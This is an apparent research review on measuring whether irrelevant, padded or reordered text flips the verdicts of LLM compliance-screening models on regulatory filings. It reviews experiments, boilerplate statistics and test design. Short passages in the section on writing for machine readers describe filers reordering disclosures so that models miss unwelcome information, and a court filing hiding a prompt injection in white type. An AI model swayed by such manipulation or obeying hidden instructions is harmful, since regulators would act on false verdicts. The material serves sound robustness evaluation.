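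One of the guard models, Latent Policy Guard, is built to apply whatever policy the user supplies. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the rule that a case violated with a version that permitted the same conduct. Only 7.1% of the verdicts changed, although the model cited the right clause 91 to 95% of the time. As with padded filings, the model could cite the right text without basing its verdict on it.

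Newer models do use the policy they receive, at least in judgments about the safety of AI agents. Besides rewording their safety policy, Weng and colleagues replaced a strict version with a lenient one that covered the same risks. The share of verdicts that changed ranged from 32% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 71% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and was 59% for GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest model they tested. Across five models, 515 of the 516 changes went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should under a more lenient policy. The researchers deliberately included many borderline cases, which raises these percentages, but random changes would be very unlikely to go so consistently in one direction.

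They also added irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers and notes from a review committee. Gemini 3 Flash changed 2.5% of its verdicts after this addition and 35% after the switch to the lenient policy. GPT-5.4-mini changed 10.5% and 61.5%, though it also changed 6.8% when rerun with no edits. Both tests are necessary because a judge whose verdicts didn't depend on the policy would pass the first one perfectly.

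### Pairing changes that matter with changes that don't

*Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to changes in the document. It studies Chinese criminal law, where the model reads the facts of a case and lists the statutes that apply. It defines invariance as the robustness rate for irrelevant edits, and change alignment as the share of relevant edits after which the answer changes.

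A relevant edit might add that the suspect surrendered to the police, which makes Article 67 on surrender apply. Change alignment gives credit for any change, even to another wrong answer. The experiments used a stricter score, based on how well the new answer matched the updated list of statutes. GPT-5.2 scored 0.74 out of 1 and produced exactly the right list in 69% of cases.

GPT-5.2's answer stayed the same in only 6% of cases after irrelevant edits, but this figure can't tell us how often a paragraph about the canteen would flip a compliance verdict. The added texts were attacks, such as invented legal authorities and orders to reach a particular verdict. The answers were also lists of about five statutes on average, so one added or dropped article counted as a change.

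Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested relevant changes on health advice. A small model wrote two answers to the same conversation, one meant to satisfy a doctor's criterion and one meant to violate it. Another small model from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B, then judged each answer against the criterion. Of 493 pairs, 37.7% received the desired pair of verdicts, 17.8% received the opposite, and the other 44.4% were sticky, meaning that both answers got the same verdict. (The paper's text puts the sticky share at 39.6%, which doesn't match its own counts.)

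Even the 37.7% overstates the judge's ability. In the same counts, it passed 59% of the satisfying answers and 40% of the violating ones. If its two verdicts on each pair were unrelated, these pass rates would still produce the desired result, a pass for the satisfying answer and a fail for the violating one, 36% of the time. The difference between the pass rates, about 20 percentage points, is more informative. Some of the failures may come from the small model that wrote the answers, since it doesn't always produce what it was asked for, although the researchers inspected the pairs by hand.

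Another test kept the answer fixed and reversed the criterion. The judge's verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for answers written by Gemma and 32.2% for answers written by Llama. Most of the unchanged verdicts were failures both times. For Gemma's answers, the judge found neither the original criterion nor its reverse satisfied in 82% of cases. Failing both is not necessarily an error. If one criterion asks for the correct dose of a drug and the other for a wrong dose, an answer that mentions no dose satisfies neither. A tester who reverses a criterion therefore has to confirm that the correct verdict also reverses.

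*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) pairs relevant edits with irrelevant ones on a different question, whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. The relevant edits are very small, such as removing "may" or deleting the conditions under which an effect occurred. Its main finding is that judges are far more stable under irrelevant edits than sensitive to relevant ones. A compliance rule can depend on equally small changes. For example, Marlow makes a commitment if its plan says it "will report" incidents, but not if it says it "aims to report" them.

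### Editing a difference out of a prospectus

In the closest example from financial supervision, Perez-Cruz and colleagues used GPT-5.5 Pro to compare Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bond prospectuses from ten large European banks with the capital rules. AT1 bonds count towards a bank's capital because investors can lose their money when the bank is in trouble. The model quoted matching passages and reported where the prospectus narrowed, expanded, omitted or contradicted the rule, or was ambiguous about it.

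Each comparison was run five times. After duplicates were merged, 193 distinct differences remained, of which 79 appeared in at least four runs and 56 in only one. The 79 went to expert review. Recurrence measures stability, so it can't reveal a difference that the model misses every time.

The researchers tested whether the procedure could find differences that mattered, using bonds from Credit Suisse and India's Yes Bank. Swiss rules required Credit Suisse's bonds to absorb losses, at the latest, before the bank received public support. Under the prospectus, only support that improved the bank's capital adequacy counted, and this wording became part of a legal dispute after the bank collapsed in 2023. A 2013 Yes Bank bond required shareholders to take losses first, but the rules in force by 2020 did not. The model found the relevant difference in all five runs for each bank, even with names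 and dates removed.

But a model might have learned about these disputes in training and report the difference without finding it in the documents. Perez-Cruz, Rishabh and Uchil tested for this in *Online annex for BIS Bulletin no 134*. They first deleted the extra condition from the Credit Suisse prospectus, so that it matched the regulation. In a second test, they restored the prospectus and added the same condition to the regulation. They did the equivalent for Yes Bank. This time they left the banks' names in, to make it easier for the model to draw on its training data. The model no longer reported the difference in any of the four tests.

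Editing the prospectus tests whether the result depends on the document, and editing the regulation tests whether it depends on the rules. Two later Yes Bank bonds provided a natural comparison, because their terms followed the new rules and the model did not report the contradiction for them.

These are good tests, and they show that the model stops reporting a difference when the difference is gone. But they cover only two well-known cases, and the annex doesn't report how many times the researchers ran each edited version. It is also unknown how many important differences the model misses. Perez-Cruz and colleagues recommend measuring this before supervisors rely on the procedure, using documents that experts have reviewed independently.

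### The two-by-two test

A tester can combine relevant and irrelevant changes by making four versions of each filing. The violation is either present or absent, and the document is either short or padded. For Marlow, the plan would promise to report within either 30 or 10 days, with or without 300 pages of unrelated policies. Suppose the model flags these shares of the filings:

| | Violation present | Violation absent | Difference |
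|---|---|---|---|
| Short document | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Padded document | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The difference in each row is the violation's influence on the verdict. Padding reduces it by

(0.90 − 0.05) − (0.55 − 0.05) = 0.35.

If the regulator tests only compliant filings, it will miss this. The model flags 5% of them with or without padding, and if it flags the same filings each time, the flip rate is zero. Among violating filings, padding changes at least 35 of every 100 verdicts. The model caught 90 of those 100 violations in the short documents, so with padding it misses at least 35 of the 90, or 39%.

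Mixing the two groups in realistic proportions also hides most of the problem. Suppose 40 of 1,000 filings contain a violation. The model flags 36 of these when they are short and 22 when they are padded, so missed violations rise from 4 to 18. Yet as few as 14 of the 1,000 verdicts, or 1.4%, may have changed.

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, found a similar pattern in a related task. Judges had to decide whether an answer cited an internet standard that a newer one had replaced. They received short descriptions of both standards and, in some runs, a line from an official-looking record. For 24 outdated citations, the researchers removed the replacement from the record, so the line wrongly described the old standard as in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 without this line but only one with it.

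On 144 correct citations, Gemini falsely reported that a standard was outdated or not yet published six times without the record and never with it. A test restricted to correct citations would have made the record look like an improvement. Catches also fell for GPT-5.5 (from 23 to 9), Claude Opus 4.5 (from 17 to 9) and Gemma 4 26B (from 13 to 0). Because the line adds a claim, the size of the effect doesn't carry over to neutral padding. A true statement also misled Gemini, which still caught only six when the line read "no replacement recorded".

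An evaluator should therefore report both the flip rate after irrelevant insertions and the influence of a real violation, which is how much it raises the flag rate in documents as long as those people actually submit. A model that always answers "compliant" has a perfect flip rate of zero, but its influence is also zero, which shows that it doesn't detect violations. The report should also include the flag rates with and without a violation, because an influence of 0.50 could come from rates of 0.55 and 0.05 or 0.95 and 0.45. The first system misses almost half the violations, while the second catches nearly all of them but flags almost half the compliant filings.

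Measuring influence takes more filings than measuring a single flag rate, because each of the four flag rates has its own sampling error. If each cell of the table has 100 filings and the cells are independent, the drop of 0.35 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.13. Using the same 100 filings for all four versions usually narrows this margin.

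## What irrelevant text do real filings contain, and how does it get there?

Real filings contain a lot of standard wording, repetition and text carried over from the previous year's filing. The median US annual report more than doubled in length between 1996 and 2013, and over that period about 29% of its words were in sentences with boilerplate phrases. Most of this text has ordinary causes, such as new disclosure rules, fear of lawsuits and the reuse of old documents, and some enters only when software converts the file. There is good evidence that companies adapt their wording to software that reads their filings, but almost none on how often they add or arrange text to mislead a language model.

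### Longer and more repetitive reports

The most detailed figures are for the 10-K. In *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017) analysed 75,991 of these reports from 10,452 companies and found that the median length rose from about 23,000 words in 1996 to almost 50,000 in 2013. The 2013 median is roughly 67,000 tokens, well beyond the length at which a risk paragraph stopped influencing Liu and Liu's main model.

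The researchers also counted the words in three kinds of recycled sentence. The table gives the median counts for the whole period, over which the median report had 37,370 words.

| Kind of text | Which sentences count | Median words | Share of median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | Those with a four-word phrase that is extremely common across companies that year | 10,882 | 29% |
| Carried over | Those with an eight-word phrase from the company's previous report | 22,500 | 60% |
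| Repeated | Those that appear word for word elsewhere in the same report | 2,276 | 6% |

The paper itself puts the carried-over share at 67%, which doesn't match its medians. The three kinds overlap, because a company can copy boilerplate from its last report. All three grew faster than the reports did. After adjustment for company size, complexity, losses and similar factors, length rose about 4% a year, boilerplate 6%, carried-over text 7% and repeated text more than 9%. Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, warned against drawing strong conclusions from any single finding in such a broad study, but the measures all moved in the same direction.

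ThinkAdvisor's *Why You Should Read Those Boring 10-K Filings* (2018) gives figures of 15,000 words for 1995 and more than 60,000 for 2017. The 1995 figure is so low that the words were probably counted differently, so the 2017 figure can't simply extend the earlier series. The article also describes research in which changes to a company's text strongly predicted later changes in its share price, so the few sentences that differ from last year's report may matter most.

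More recent counts cover only the risk factors, the section in which a company describes what could harm its business. In 2020 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) changed its rules to make this section shorter and less generic. Kingsley, Solomon and Jaconi (2024), in *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier*, studied 434 large US companies in the S&P 500 index and found that the section instead grew from an average of 12.2 pages before the change to 13.7 pages in the fourth year after it. Over 45% of the companies lengthened the section in the latest year.

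A year later, among 427 companies, that share had risen to over 56% and the average had reached 14.3 pages, according to Kingsley and Jaconi (2026), in *Limited Risk Disclosure Updates Despite Political and Economic Volatility*. Some of the new text was surely relevant to investors, since trade policy and much else changed in that period. But nearly a third of the companies still listed hazards such as natural disasters and the loss of key staff under a "general risk factors" heading, which the SEC discourages.

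Japan had a similar experience after a 2019 reform asked companies for specific risk descriptions in plain language. Aikawa and Yoshida (2026), in *Assessing Post-Reform Changes in Risk Disclosure Quality*, followed 1,977 listed companies from 2015 to 2024. The typical risk section grew from roughly 2,100 characters to 3,400, while the boilerplate share stayed at 33%. Similarity to the previous year's text fell only from 0.96 to 0.92, where 1 means identical. The reform had some effect, as the sections came to overlap more with the companies' stated strategies. The 33% is not comparable with the American 29%, because the Japanese study counted longer phrases as boilerplate and required fewer companies to share them.

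Newer subjects seem to follow the same pattern. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of British annual reports, cites an analysis of over 30,000 US filings in which mentions of AI risks grew steeply but descriptions of how companies limit those risks remained generic. The study's own results suggest the same for British reports.

### Recycled text can be relevant, and short sections can be empty

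None of these figures measures irrelevant text directly. If Marlow has promised in every plan since 2021 to report incidents within 30 days, the promise counts as carried-over text even though the verdict depends on it. A new paragraph about the canteen would be irrelevant but count as neither boilerplate nor carried-over text.

Some sections contain almost nothing. Gun (2026), in *From Prompt to Variable*, collected 15,600 10-Ks filed between 2000 and 2025 and found a risk factors section in 12,398 of them. In 1,271 of those, about 10%, the section was a placeholder of under 1,000 characters. Most placeholders were notices that the company was exempt from the requirement, as smaller companies are. Others were cross-references or lines from the table of contents, which the software that split the reports presumably mistook for the section. Gun sampled equal numbers of filings from each year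 and from three size groups, so the 10% describes the sample, not US filers in general.

If a screening system sends the model only one section and that section is a placeholder, an exempt company might look as if it had failed to disclose its risks, particularly if the system treats missing evidence as non-compliance. The relevant text may also be in another section. Gun had Google's Gemma 4 26B look for named events, such as the 2008 financial crisis, that had affected each company. In the 8,987 filings suitable for this comparison, the model found at least one event in 34% when it read only the risk factors and in 46% when it also read the business description and management's discussion of results. Sending more sections recovers such evidence but also adds more irrelevant text.

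### Why filers write it

New rules explain most of the growth in 10-Ks. Dyer and colleagues sorted the reports' contents into 150 topics, using a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together. Three topics accounted for virtually all the added length: fair-value accounting, internal controls and risk factors. Each grew sharply in the year its new rule took effect. Companies to which a rule was less relevant also wrote more about it, often in boilerplate, probably because they had to cover the subject but had little to say about it.

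The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Optimizing the U.S. Public Company Disclosure Framework* (2026) describes the same pressure. The SEC's main disclosure regulation has over 100 separate items, and companies must answer most of them whether or not the information is important to investors. The committee campaigns for fewer requirements, so it has a reason to emphasise their drawbacks. SEC chairman Paul Atkins also acknowledged, in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), that the resulting disclosures don't always reflect what a reasonable investor would consider important.

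Legal caution is another cause. Shareholders sue companies for failing to warn them of risks, and the committee argues that companies now write many risk factors to defend themselves in court. US law also protects some forecasts from lawsuits if meaningful warnings accompany them, which Kingsley and colleagues suggest as a reason for keeping generic risks in the report. Gibson Dunn's *Considerations for Preparing Your 2025 Form 10-K* (2026) encourages companies to add a passage explaining that any past events they mention are only examples, expressly to protect against litigation. If many companies follow this advice, the passage becomes boilerplate.

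This account could still be right even though Dyer and colleagues found that litigation risk did little to explain the growth of 10-Ks. They tested whether changes in companies' circumstances, including their exposure to lawsuits, could explain the trend. A constant fear of lawsuits shared by all companies would not show up as a trend, but it could lead them to answer each new rule with long, generic text. Atkins has considered moving common hazards from company filings to a shared repository, according to Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026). That would remove some of the boilerplate without exposing companies to more lawsuits, if courts accepted a reference to the repository as sufficient warning.

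Most filers start from an earlier filing. Aikawa and Yoshida note that Japanese companies often draft their risk section by revising last year's text, and DLA Piper's *Updating Form 10-K for fiscal year 2025 and other annual reporting* (2026) describes the work for American filers as updating the main sections for the past year's developments. Revision makes it easy to leave in text that no longer applies, and Gibson Dunn reminds its clients to remove stale risk factors.

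Many companies also repeat the whole section in their quarterly reports, according to the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, although the SEC discourages this. The practice seems to be rare among the largest companies. Kingsley and Jaconi found that only 30 out of 427 restated all their risk factors in the first quarterly report after early April 2025. Most of those 30 had amended fewer than 20 risk factors. The average company has 32, so much of the restated text was probably unchanged.

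Language models may become a new source of padding. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) found that AI-drafted documents about drug studies were three to five times as long as documents written by experts. The drafts repeated identical lists in consecutive paragraphs and described laboratory methods several times. It is unclear how much of this padding remains after editing and reaches a regulator, and newer models may write more concisely.

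Some irrelevant text appears because the same document also has to satisfy another law. In *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites*, Alashwali and Alhuzali (2026) had GPT-5 check 91 privacy policies against four requirements of Saudi Arabia's data protection law, and compared its answers with their own. In ten cases, GPT-5's answer was more favourable than theirs where a policy used another law's terms or addressed customers in several regions. For example, some policies promised "access" to personal data, which includes the right to a copy under European law, but Saudi law treats the two rights separately. The researchers counted these cases as differences of interpretation, not outright model errors, but the policies are still a realistic example of on-topic text that could cause a missed violation.

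Appended documents have a similar effect. Companies file important contracts as exhibits to their 10-Ks, and DLA Piper advises them to remove from the index any exhibits that no longer apply. Suppose Marlow attaches a contract that requires its cloud provider to report security incidents to Marlow within ten days. The contract belongs in the filing, but the deadline binds the cloud provider rather than Marlow. The old covenants that may have confused the Erste Bank prototype were also genuine text about the wrong agreement.

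### Text that enters through file handling

A screening model may receive text that the filer never considered part of the document. Alashwali and Alhuzali found two clear errors in GPT-5's 364 answers, both caused by web page footers. The model mistook general contact details or a link to a form for the complaints procedure that the law requires, so it passed both policies on a requirement that the researchers judged they had not met. The researchers inferred the cause from the text and the model's explanations, without rerunning the check with the footers removed. Their explanation is plausible because the policies themselves offered no such procedure.

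The researchers found other conversion problems before they gave the policies to the model. One page looked blank in the browser, although its code contained a full privacy policy. Other sites put the policy in a pop-up window or a PDF file that the extraction software couldn't read. The researchers corrected these by hand, so their effect on the verdicts is unknown, but a regulator checking thousands of sites would need software to catch them.

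GPT-5's answers also revealed four errors by the researchers, for example in a policy of 5,930 words, about three times the average length, and in one that scattered its statements on data retention across 12 sections. But one policy consisted entirely of headings, perhaps from an unfinished template, and GPT-5 gave it partial credit for three of the four requirements because the headings contained words from the questions.

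Office files can differ in the same way from what a reviewer sees on the screen. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, compared the output of ten common extraction tools with the normal display in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Every tool left out something visible, included something hidden, or did both. Li then looked for the features responsible in 2,229 ordinary files from an archive of government documents and from national open-data portals:

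- 7% of Word files contained hidden text, 56% had text in footers and 13% had footnotes.
- 71% of presentations had speaker notes, which the audience doesn't see.
- In 7% of spreadsheets, a displayed number differed materially from the stored one, usually because the sheet showed figures in thousands or another larger unit.

Hidden text and speaker notes are ordinary features of filings made in good faith. Hidden text might be an old draft, and speaker notes might include remarks the author never meant to submit. The model can treat this text like any other part of the filing, but a reviewer who opens the file to find out why the verdict changed will not see it.

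The percentages show how often the features occur, not how often a model misreads a file. The misreading rate depends on the extraction tool, because some tools read hidden text and others skip it. There is also no simple rule for what to discard. Removing footers would have prevented both errors on the Saudi policies, but a footer or footnote in another document may contain the exception that decides the case. Li sampled government files in general rather than compliance filings, which may have more footnotes or fewer hidden passages.

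### Writing for machine readers

The best evidence of deliberate adaptation comes from *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023). They estimated how much of a company's readership was software by counting bulk downloads of its filings from the SEC's website. In a summary of the working paper on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they report that companies expecting more machine downloads filed documents that were easier for software to process. A one standard deviation increase in expected machine downloads went with a 0.24 standard deviation increase in machine readability. Other downloads had no meaningful relationship with machine readability.

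This correlation could have other explanations. For instance, companies with modern reporting departments might both attract automated investors and produce tidier files. The researchers' evidence on wording is stronger. In 2011, two finance scholars published a list of words that are negative in financial documents, and investors soon built it into their software. Companies with many machine readers began avoiding these words only after the list came out. They did not begin avoiding the negative words on an older general-purpose list, which human readers had known for years. A general shift towards cheerful writing would probably have affected both lists.

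The published version of the study adds a second event, the 2018 release of BERT, an early language model from Google. Cao and colleagues also found a stronger effect in companies that had more to gain, such as those that needed outside financing, and in companies that had less to fear from lawsuits.

The study shows that companies adapt their filings to the software they expect to read them. They chose different words and used formatting that was easier for software to process, but the study doesn't show them adding irrelevant text. The easier formatting may even have helped software extract the right information. The study also concerns investors' programs, some of which used a published list of words. By contrast, a company that wants to influence a regulator's screening model usually won't know which model or prompt the regulator uses, although it could experiment with publicly available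 models.

There is much less evidence that companies now write to mislead language models. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (May 2026) reports that some companies draft filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down unwelcome information, but it names no such company and gives no number. Its example comes from a class taught by Bradford Levy, a professor at the University of Chicago. Students reorder the paragraphs and sections of a company's disclosure, without rewriting them, to get a more favourable response from a model. Other students then try to undo the effect. The exercise shows that some models give less weight to the middle of a document, which fits the experiments on position described earlier.

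Levy's exercise shows what a company could do. Reordering adds no text, so a verdict-flip test based on insertions would not detect it. It would also be hard to prove that a company had reordered a filing on purpose, because the order of many paragraphs is a matter of taste.

Prompt injection leaves clearer evidence of intent. *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One* (Lee and Wood, 2026) describes a man representing himself in a Connecticut court who, in July 2026, hid a message to AI models in a filing in tiny white type. The judge sanctioned him even though the court did not use AI to read filings.

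Nobody knows how often filers add harmless-looking text to influence a screening model. A paragraph added for this purpose can look exactly like one that a cautious lawyer added or that somebody forgot to delete. Many of the documents that regulators screen, such as Marlow's incident plan, are also confidential, so outside researchers can't compare them from year to year as they do with 10-Ks, but a regulator could. If it announced that a language model would screen one type of filing from a certain date, it could measure whether those filings became longer or more generic afterwards than filings that people still read. Like the comparison of word lists before and after 2011, this would reveal any general shift in how companies write without requiring proof of any one company's motives.

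## How well do flip tests reflect real submissions?

A flip rate from artificial insertions shows that irrelevant text can change a screening model's verdict, but it is only a rough guide to how often this happens with real filings. Real filings differ from test documents, and filers rarely add the kinds of paragraphs testers choose. Some of these differences make the measured rate too high and others too low, so a regulator has to consider each one separately.

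### The case for artificial insertions

In an insertion test, the two versions of each filing differ only by the added paragraph, and the correct verdict stays the same. If verdicts change more often than they do when the model screens the unchanged filing twice, the paragraph is the cause. A regulator could avoid artificial text by comparing real filings that contain a lot of irrelevant text with real filings that contain little, but those filings would come from different companies. A large group with many subsidiaries probably files a longer report and also presents harder questions. If the model made more mistakes on the longer reports, the regulator couldn't tell whether the irrelevant text caused them.

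Writing the whole document gives the tester even more control. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, took real job advertisements and had two LLMs write resumes for them. Some resumes met exactly the required qualifications, while others lacked a few or had extra ones, so the researchers knew which candidate was stronger. No model could have seen these resumes in training, which is hard to guarantee for published documents.

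The researchers checked 80 pairs by hand and removed four with minor errors. They report that their results also held for real resumes, so artificial documents can reveal genuine weaknesses, at least in this task. They caution that a good score is necessary but not sufficient, because a model that handles simple comparisons may still fail on messier ones.

### Test documents and real filings

Testers often have to write their own documents because the real ones are confidential or don't exist yet. When Marino and colleagues built AIReg-Bench, they found almost no public technical documentation for the EU AI Act. Such documentation may stay scarce for a while because the EU has postponed the duties for many high-risk AI systems to December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*).

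The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini write 120 excerpts about fictional AI systems for purposes such as credit scoring and exam proctoring. Three legal experts rated the plausibility of each excerpt from 1 to 5, and the median rating was 4. The researchers' first attempts, with simpler prompts, had produced violations too obvious to be realistic.

A plausible document can still be unusually easy to judge. Each excerpt deals with a single article of the Act, so it contains little of the unrelated material that surrounds a violation in a real filing. The model will probably have a wider margin on such a document, which makes the measured flip rate too low.

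The experts also disagreed about which systems complied. Their agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Marino and colleagues consider this too low for strong conclusions. Two of the six experts, with opposite leanings, caused much of the disagreement, and without them the figure would have been 0.786. Three experts gave one excerpt about credit scoring compliance scores of 1, 5 and 5, and the answer key uses the median, 5. A change from "compliant" to "non-compliant" on this excerpt would therefore count as an error, although one of the three would agree with the new verdict.

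A tester could drop disputed documents to get a cleaner answer key, but many of them are probably close calls, so dropping them would lower the flip rate further.

### SEC reviews as a source of test documents

Past reviews by regulators offer real filings with known defects. When a company prepares to sell shares to the public in the US, SEC staff read its registration filing and send comments. The company then replies and files amended versions. In *FilingLoop*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 380 rounds of such reviews for 96 companies and split 3,012 staff comments into 6,099 separate requirements. For example, a company that attributes its 40% revenue growth simply to strong demand might have to explain what drove the demand.

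A tester could insert irrelevant text into one of the original filings and check whether the model still notices a defect that the SEC staff found. If the company later fixed the defect, the tester could also estimate the defect's influence by comparing the original with the amended filing. This comparison would not fully isolate the defect's influence, because an amendment often changes other passages too. Some comments are also unsuitable as labels, because only about three quarters of the requirements called for a change to the filing. The rest asked for other things, such as an explanation to the staff.

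The collection contains no filings known to be fully compliant. The SEC can finish a review without finding every problem, so the researchers did not treat the end of a review as proof of compliance. Without known compliant filings, the collection is better suited to measuring missed violations than false flags. Nearly all of the filings concern initial public offerings, and only two review rounds deal with annual reports. The filings and letters are also public, so a model's training data may have included information about a case.

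*FilingLoop* tested whether models could find the defects without seeing the staff's comments. The best system, running on GPT-6.1 Sol, raised concerns that covered only 37% of the requirements. A flip rate for a system like this would leave out the other 63%, which it missed even before any text was inserted. The defects it does find are probably the more obvious ones, which would also keep the flip rate low. A question that names the rule should be easier, but nobody has tested this on these filings.

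### The text that filers actually add

Companies rarely pad their filings with text as unrelated as a canteen menu. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) found that the number of passages about AI in SEC filings grew about sixfold between 2017–2022 and 2023–2025. Passages that reported actual use of AI grew only about threefold, so their share fell from roughly one in four to one in seven. If a rule required companies to disclose where they use AI, most of these passages would be on topic but would not provide the required information.

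A test that inserts only neutral filler will tend to understate the effect of ordinary additions, especially those that add claims. A test that uses invented legal authorities or other deliberate attacks will overstate that effect.

The tester can correct for this by measuring a flip rate for each kind of text and weighting it by how common that kind is. If kind k has the flip rate Fₖ and accounts for a share wₖ of the additions, the expected flip rate is

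F = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + w₃F₃ + w₄F₄.

The numbers in this example are invented:

| Kind of added text | Flip rate in the test | Share of real additions | Contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral filler | 1% | 10% | 0.1 |
| Boilerplate | 2% | 45% | 0.9 |
| On-topic text without evidence | 5% | 30% | 1.5 |
| Claim-adding text | 10% | 15% | 1.5 |
| All additions | | 100% | 4.0 |

A test with neutral filler alone would have given a rate of 1%, and a plain average of the four rates would be 4.5%. The weighted rate of 4% depends heavily on the estimated shares. If boilerplate and claim-adding text each made up 30% of the additions, the weighted rate would be 5.2%.

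The calculation assumes that each filing gains one passage of one kind, but real filings usually contain several. If a filing contained one passage of each kind and each had its own independent chance of flipping the verdict, at least one would do so in

1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 17%

of filings. Passages don't really act independently, though. Two that push in opposite directions can cancel, and several weak ones can together flip a verdict that none of them would flip alone. The tester should therefore also insert realistic mixtures.

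An estimate of missed violations should use the share of each kind of passage in filings that break the rule, because a company with something to hide may make more claims than others. An LLM can sort the passages by kind, but its labels need checking. In *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, correcting the model's labels with an audited sample raised the estimated share of passages about actual use by nearly five percentage points.

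Combining flip rates from different studies is riskier, since two researchers who both add "boilerplate" may add very different paragraphs. *perturber* (2026) presents software that addresses this problem for text edits in general by standardizing the definitions of 68 kinds of edit. The software also measures how well each edit preserves meaning, which exposed two defects in the edits. Researchers who test insertions could at least publish the exact text they added.

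### Rewritten resumes and climate disclosures

Two studies used changes closer to those that occur in practice, but their results are not flip rates for single documents. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and produced five versions of each resume. The original used bullet points, and the other four were wordier, written in paragraphs, polished in the style of AI prose, or damaged by layout errors like those text extraction causes. Software checked that each resume contained the required facts and no new relevant skills, and it accepted 505 of the 510.

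Small open models scored each resume separately, and the researchers compared the scores of two candidates for the same job. When both resumes switched to a new style, the outcome changed in 29.6% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B and 41.4% for Mistral 7B.

A new style can reverse the order of two candidates even if both still pass. Suppose the pass mark is 50 and two candidates score 70 and 68. If the new style moves their scores to 66 and 69, the order reverses but both still pass. If two other candidates drop from 52 and 51 to 49 and 48, both verdicts flip but the order stays the same. Converting a reversal rate into a flip rate therefore requires the individual scores and the pass mark.

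Several features of the study also raise its figures. One in five pairs matched candidates at the same level of competence, where a small change in either score can alter the order. The figures include changes from a wrong order to the right one. Chen and Xiao report no repeat runs with unchanged inputs, so some of the changes may be random.

The wordier resumes, which come closest to an insertion test, changed 25% of Qwen2.5 7B's comparisons, while layout errors changed 47%. This breakdown covers only one model, which was not clearly better at ranking candidates than simple word matching. But if the pattern holds more widely, a test that only adds text to clean documents misses the more damaging changes that occur when software converts a file.

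Chuang, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging It, Washing It*, took 100 European companies' real answers to a questionnaire about their emission targets and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them to make the companies look greener. The same model scored the original and rewritten answers from 1 to 5. Scores rose by an average of 0.24 when the rewrite had to preserve both the facts and the length, 0.56 when it had to preserve only the facts, and 0.63 when it had to preserve neither.

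An average rise of 0.24 could flip many verdicts if most companies were just below the pass mark, or none if they were far from it. The correct verdict may also have changed, because GPT-4o-mini sometimes invented facts even when the prompt told it not to. One company had reported only a target of using 25% less refrigerant gas, but in the version without limits it claimed to have already achieved a 10% reduction. A model that sees only the text can't detect that this is false, so a higher score is not necessarily a mistake.

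Even small rises in score made weak companies harder to pick out. None of the 100 companies was on the questionnaire organiser's list of leaders. On a measure of how far apart two sets of scores are, the gap between these companies and the leaders fell from 0.17 to 0.11 when the rewriting preserved facts and length, and to 0.03 when it had to preserve only the facts. A regulator that inspects the lowest scorers first might therefore overlook some weak companies. Insertion tests involve no rewording, so they tend to understate how much a filer's overall presentation can affect the verdict.

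### Amount and position

A 100-word paragraph makes up 20% of a 500-word test document but only 0.2% of a 50,000-word annual report. If the proportion of irrelevant text matters most, as the results for Laya suggest, tests on short documents overestimate the flip rate for long submissions.

A real annual report already contains thousands of words of boilerplate, so an insertion test measures only the effect of one more paragraph. If the existing boilerplate has caused the model to miss a violation, the filing doesn't count towards the flip rate, which makes the rate too low. To measure the effect of the existing text, a tester would have to remove it, as Liu and Liu did with real risk disclosures in 10-Ks. The tester would first have to confirm that the correct verdict doesn't depend on the boilerplate.

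Many tests add all the text at one end of the document, whereas irrelevant text in a real filing usually surrounds the evidence. This difference can bias the measured flip rate in either direction, depending on the model. Text placed before the evidence hurt Laya's performance most, so for a similar model, a test that adds text only at the end would underestimate the flip rate. Testers can reduce this bias by keeping the relevant passage at about the same relative position where it usually appears in past filings. However, filers have some freedom to change that position, as in the reordering exercise that Bloomberg Government describes.

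### The system in use

Small changes to the prompt can raise or lower the measured rate. When Chen and Xiao switched from plain prompts to each model's built-in chat format, the share of changed comparisons fell from 35.7% to 29.6% for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 36.3% to 45.6% for Gemma 2 2B. The software around the model can also affect results. In *FilingLoop*, GPT-6.1 Sol found and fixed between 22% and 28% of the requirements, depending on the framework it ran in.

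A stricter prompt changes which verdicts are close calls. On AIReg-Bench, o3-mini rated compliance higher than the median expert did on 54% of the excerpts and lower on only 2%. GPT-4o was also too lenient. Asking it for harsh, critical answers reduced this bias but also reduced its agreement with the experts on the other three measures. With a stricter prompt, an insertion might cause fewer missed violations and more false flags.

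If the system uses retrieval, a test that puts the whole document in the prompt will usually overstate the effect of neutral filler. It may understate the effect of on-topic text, which can displace the evidence from the retrieved passages. Human review makes the final number of false flags lower than you would expect from the flip rate.

Compliance specialists told Marino and colleagues that real assessments often involve long exchanges between lawyers, technical staff and regulators. A follow-up question might expose a mistaken verdict, so a test that scores only the model's first answer may overstate the final error rate.

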